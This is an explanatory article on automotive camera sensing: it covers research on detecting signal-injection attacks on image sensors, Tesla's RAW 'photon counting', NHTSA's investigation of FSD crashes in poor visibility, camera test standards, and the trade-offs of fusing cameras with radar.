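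In *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) detect interference using covered pixels, which never receive light. Many sensors have a few columns of them for measuring the black level. The scene cannot affect their readings, so a sudden increase in their variation suggests interference. On the main sensor tested, the method missed 2.7% of attacked frames and raised a false alarm in 2.7% of normal ones. On the other three sensors, these error rates were between 0.9% and 4.2%. The check took 0.135 milliseconds per frame on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. A neural network that did the same job almost perfectly needed 100 to 200 milliseconds.

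Commercial sensors rarely give users access to the covered pixels, so the researchers imitated them by covering ordinary ones. At 30 frames per second, a false alarm rate of 2.7% means nearly one false alarm per second, so a practical system would have to combine several frames. The researchers estimated the chance of missing an attack for 30 frames in a row as 0.027³⁰, which is practically zero. This assumes the misses are independent, but an attack too weak to detect in one frame will probably be too weak in the next. The method also can't detect misleading light or printed patterns, because neither affects the covered pixels. It would still suit a camera without an ISP, since a model that reads RAW images also needs the black level.

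Consistency checks cover more kinds of attack by looking for contradictions between images. The detector that Sahu and colleagues propose compares three cameras with overlapping views and two successive frames. It classified all 4,450 simulated test samples correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics card. But its training data contained the same three attacks as the test data, and the researchers assumed that the attacker didn't know about the detector. Methods trained only on normal images recognised the blur but couldn't reliably distinguish the other two attacks from normal images. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how the detector would handle a new attack.

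*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) looks for contradictions between the boxes from an object detector and the outlines from a segmentation network. The method works with one camera but requires running two networks.

A second type of sensor helps only if the system stops relying on the camera during an attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that attacks on the camera strongly affected a system that also had radar, while the tested attacks on the radar had much less effect. The study recommends estimating each sensor's reliability at any moment, but leaves the added delay, extra computation and any loss of accuracy in normal conditions to future work. The driving systems in the *AD²* simulation also had other sensors that kept working, but the blur still affected their driving.

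### How often attacks happen

These experiments cannot show how often people attack cameras in practice, because the researchers assume an attacker who is already in place with the right equipment. The ISO 21434 ratings describe how harmful and feasible an attack is, not how often attacks happen.

Distance alone rules out many attackers. When Zhang and colleagues tested the covered pixels, interference from 20 centimetres away had no visible effect on the image. They estimate that doubling the distance requires about four times the power. By that rule, an attack from 10 metres would need about 40,000 times the power of one from 5 centimetres.

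A successful attack on a detector may also leave the car's behaviour unchanged. In another survey with the short title *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined 121 papers on attacks against vehicle sensors. They point out that an error affects the car's behaviour only if it persists through the combination of data from different sensors, and through planning and control. For example, a false pedestrian in one frame may disappear when the software compares several frames.

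A lack of reported attacks wouldn't prove that they are rare either. Interference that lasts a few frames can look like an ordinary fault, and if the vehicle doesn't save its sensor data, investigators can't tell which it was.

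## What products and crash investigations show

Manufacturers already sell products that use several of the ideas researchers have tested in laboratories. Their technical documents are a good guide to what a product does, but they rarely include comparisons with an ordinary camera on the same task.

### Sensors and processors on the market

Sony announced the IMX500, the sensor with a built-in network accelerator, in 2020. The buyer loads a network onto the chip and chooses whether the chip outputs the full picture, a crop of it, or only the network's results. Hobbyists have been able to buy the sensor in the Raspberry Pi AI Camera for about $70 since 2024. Its Bayer filters are conventional, so Sony has moved the network closer to the pixels without redesigning the pixels for a network.

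Some car cameras replace the Bayer pattern, often with one red and three clear filters in each 2×2 block. If a clear pixel collects three times as much light as a green one, a pixel on the sleeve in the street scene gets 300 photons instead of 100, and its signal-to-noise ratio rises from 10 to 17. The red pixel still helps to tell a tail light from a headlamp, but the camera can no longer separate green from blue. Engineers arrived at this pattern by thinking about what a driving system needs rather than by training filters on a detector's errors.

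In many cars, the same camera supplies a dashboard display and a neural network. Automotive ISPs, including Arm's, can process the sensor's data separately for each, so the driver's picture can have pleasing contrast without affecting the network's input. Both streams still share a lens, filters and usually an exposure, so any compromise in those affects both.

### What Tesla has said about its cameras

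Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which the driver must supervise at all times, is the most prominent product that gives its network lightly processed data. In April 2025, Tesla announced what it called direct photon counting. Tesla presented this as a breakthrough that eliminates camera degradation in glare, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a document from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, described the method as bypassing the ISP, so "photon counting" apparently means giving the network RAW readings.

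How much this could help depends on what the glare has done. When the sun shines into a lens, some of its light scatters inside and lands all over the sensor. Suppose it adds the same number of photons to the dark sleeve and the grey wall of the street scene, where a pixel is full at 5,000:

| Stray light per pixel | Sleeve | Wall | Difference | Photon noise in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
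| None | 100 | 400 | 300 | 22 |
| 2,000 photons | 2,100 | 2,400 | 300 | 67 |
| 6,000 photons | 5,000 (clipped) | 5,000 (clipped) | 0 | – |
| 6,000 photons, a quarter of the exposure time | 1,525 | 1,600 | 75 | 56 |

With 2,000 stray photons, the edge of the sleeve is still well above the noise. A standard gamma curve puts the two surfaces 11 levels apart out of 255, compared with 38 without glare, and a tone curve that compresses highlights could bring them even closer together. Bypassing these ISP steps might help a network here. It can't help with 6,000 stray photons, because the sensor has clipped and the RAW image contains no edge. A shorter exposure prevents the clipping but leaves a difference between the surfaces that is barely larger than the noise.

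Tesla probably chose to give its network RAW data to improve the network's accuracy, and if so, that choice counts as co-design. Tesla's public statements don't establish whether it chose its lenses, colour filters or exposure settings for the same reason. Tesla gave the regulator a presentation on photon counting in July 2025, but its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) argues that releasing the presentation would reveal how its camera hardware and software process data, including in low visibility. Two weeks later, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) recorded that another Tesla response was entirely confidential. Tesla's cars therefore provide evidence about at most one processing choice, and only if we know which cars used it.

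### The investigation of FSD in poor visibility

NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after reports of four crashes in poor visibility with FSD in use. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

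NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's FSD fails to detect that its cameras' view has deteriorated and to warn the driver appropriately. This alleged defect is narrower than a general inability of cameras to see in fog. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

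Tesla created its system for detecting degradation when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

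On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). They cover photon counting, the design of the warnings, and an internal Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us". The answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on photon counting, the radar document and the details of each crash.

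An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall (快科技, *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件*, 2026). The case was apparently still open in early December 2026, because 试驾备忘录's *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (2026), an AI-written article of 5 December, discusses the investigation without mentioning a closure or a recall.

### How a car can notice that it cannot see

A detector that finds no car in a foggy picture gives the same output as one looking at an empty road. Confidence scores don't help, because the detector assigns them only to objects it has found. Something else has to judge whether the picture is good enough to trust. NHTSA's letter names two Tesla components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", which appear to be classifiers trained for this purpose. The agency asked how many of their training examples show fog, glare or airborne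 dust, and how often the classifiers are wrong.

The judgement has to come early. A car travelling at speed *v* needs a distance of

$$d=v\,(t_w+t_r)+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop, where *t*_w is the time the system takes to notice the problem and alert the driver, *t*_r the driver's reaction time and *a* the braking deceleration. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with one second for the system, two for the driver and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 90 + 75 = 165 metres. If fog hides a stationary vehicle until it is 60 metres away, the car reaches it in two seconds, before the driver has even touched the brake. Stopping within 60 metres would require a speed of about 50 km/h. The system therefore has to react to the fog itself, well before there is anything to hit. NHTSA asked Tesla for each of these delays, from the moment an obscured area comes into view to the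 moment FSD hands over control.

The system could warn more readily, but it would then give more false alarms. Suppose visibility is dangerous in one minute out of every 1,000, and the classifier catches 95% of those minutes but also gives an alert in 1% of the safe ones. In 10,000 minutes, it would give about 10 correct alerts and 100 false ones. Drivers would soon learn to ignore a warning that is wrong nine times out of ten. If the system also slowed the car at each alert, it would endanger the traffic behind.

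NHTSA has asked which Tesla updates since April 2023 were meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they made the system miss more real cases. It also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Electrek (2026) describes this as softening a warning that the system can't see. Tesla's reasons are not public. It may have been responding to too many false alerts, but a driver looking away from the screen will notice a chime sooner than a yellow message.

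Photon counting could make the warning system less accurate even if it improves detection. A classifier trained to recognise glare in finished pictures would receive input unlike its training data if Tesla switched it to RAW readings. The same kind of covariate shift reduced detectors' performance in the laboratory. NHTSA asked whether Tesla adjusted the classifiers' thresholds when it developed or deployed photon counting. Tesla's answer would show whether it treated the camera, the detector and the warning as one system.

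### Whether a standard test would catch the problem

The engineering association IEEE's standard number 2020 covers the image quality of car cameras, both those that show pictures to drivers and those that feed recognition systems. It gives test methods for properties such as noise, dynamic range, flicker and stray light. A manufacturer can use such tests to measure how much haze the sun would cause in a lens before putting it in a car.

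The standard's working group also developed a measure with recognition in mind, called contrast detection probability. It is the chance that the contrast a camera records is close to the true contrast:

$$\text{CDP}=P\big(|K_{\text{meas}}-K|\le\delta K\big)$$

Here *K* is the true contrast, *K*_meas the recorded contrast and *δ* the permitted error. Contrast can be defined as the difference between two brightnesses divided by their sum, which gives 300/500 = 0.6 for the wall and the sleeve. With a permitted error of 50%, the recorded value must be between 0.3 and 0.9. It nearly always falls within that range when there is no glare. With 2,000 stray photons per pixel, the recorded contrast drops to 300/4,500, or about 0.07, and the CDP is practically zero.

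But the edge in that picture is still 4.5 times as large as the noise, so a network trained on hazy pictures could find it. A camera can therefore fail on CDP and still supply the information a model needs. CDP is more relevant to recognition than a viewer's opinion of the picture, but it doesn't predict how many pedestrians a particular network would miss. Testing the camera also can't show whether the car's software will detect the haze and alert the driver in time, which is the subject of EA26002.

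### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla bases its case for cameras on how humans drive. On the company's April 2025 earnings call, Musk compared the car's cameras and neural networks with human eyes and brains and concluded that "the same strengths and weaknesses will be present" (Rev, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*). He also argued that cameras and a general-purpose AI system can work anywhere, while competitors rely on "very expensive sensors" and detailed maps that go out of date.

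NHTSA is investigating whether the car can detect when its view is poor, and this is where the comparison with people is weakest. People also see badly in fog, but they usually know it and can slow down. A car that can't detect poor visibility lacks that advantage, even if it sees as well as a person.

Tesla's technical argument is that sensors can contradict each other. As 试驾备忘录 summarises it, Musk considers the resulting confusion riskier than relying on one kind of sensor, and Tesla dropped a high-precision radar of its own because it lowered the system's effective signal-to-noise ratio. A simple example shows how a second sensor can cause trouble. Suppose that in glare, the camera misses 20% of stopped cars and the radar misses 10%. The camera mistakes an overhead sign for an obstacle 0.1% of the time, and the radar does so 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, the result depends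 on how the car combines them:

| Rule for braking | Stopped cars missed | False braking at signs |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 20% | 0.1% |
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 2% | 1.1% |
| Brake only if both do | 28% | 0.001% |

Adding radar makes one kind of error worse under either rule. But an ideal system would never do worse with radar than without it, because it could ignore the radar whenever the camera was more reliable. Tesla's argument is therefore about how well actual software combines the two. Similarly, detectors sometimes score lower on RAW images even though those images contain more information. The attacks on a system with both a camera and radar showed that combining sensors well is difficult.

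The case for combining different kinds of sensor is that they fail in different conditions. InsideEVs points out that Tesla's approach leaves no real redundancy. Car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times larger than a typical fog droplet, so it penetrates fog and dust that scatter visible light. It also measures distance and speed directly, which suits tracking a vehicle ahead. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, emits its own light and copes better with glare than a camera does. But its wavelengths are close to those of visible light, so thick fog scatters them too. Radar should help with all three conditions in NHTSA's letter, and lidar mainly with glare.

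Cost has become a weaker objection to lidar. 试驾备忘录 reports that lidar in China now costs on the order of 1,000 yuan (roughly $140) and that carmakers are fitting it to cars priced at around 100,000 yuan. Musk's position may have been less absolute than it sounds. According to 快科技, relaying an Electrek report, Musk wrote in a private message that high-resolution radar with vision would be better than vision alone, but held at the time that no satisfactory radar existed.

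"Radar Saves Us" may contain better evidence. NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests that radar had prevented some failures, but the contents are not public, so it could describe a handful of cases or a large test. NHTSA also asked for Tesla's tests in poor visibility from before and after the company dropped radar. Those results could be compared directly if Tesla didn't also change the network.

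### What nine crashes can establish

If the same cars drove the same miles again, chance alone could easily produce anything from 4 to 17 crashes instead of nine. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly, so the true number may be higher.

The larger problem is that the number of miles FSD has driven in poor visibility is unknown. Nine crashes would be 0.9 per million miles if FSD had covered 10 million miles in fog, glare and dust, but 0.009 if it had covered a billion. Judging either rate would also require the crash rate of people driving similar cars in the same conditions. NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage by model and driving mode, but not by visibility, and only from July 2024, seven months after the fatal crash. The agency selected these crashes because visibility was poor, so they also can't show how much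 poor visibility raises the risk.

Outsiders have even less information. According to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026), a federal judge ruled in a lawsuit brought by the Washington Post that Tesla's hardware and software versions and its crash narratives are confidential. Without knowing the versions, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can compare cars that had photon counting with cars that did not. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, raise a similar concern about the redacted federal records of three other deaths.

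Even a complete record of one crash might not reveal the cause. Low sun could scatter in a dirty windscreen, the sensor could saturate, the network could stop detecting the car ahead, the failsafe could miss the glare, and the driver could be looking at a phone. A change to any of these might have prevented the collision. The driver's expectations matter too. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk, including a post claiming that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions, and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has.

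NHTSA asked Tesla to assess, for every crash, whether photon counting would have improved detection and the car's response, which comes close to a test of co-design. Tesla could answer by running the recorded sensor data through both versions of the processing, each with a network trained for it, and comparing when each detects the obstacle. That would hold the lens, sensor, scene and driver constant, but the car would need to have saved its RAW readings, not just a finished video.
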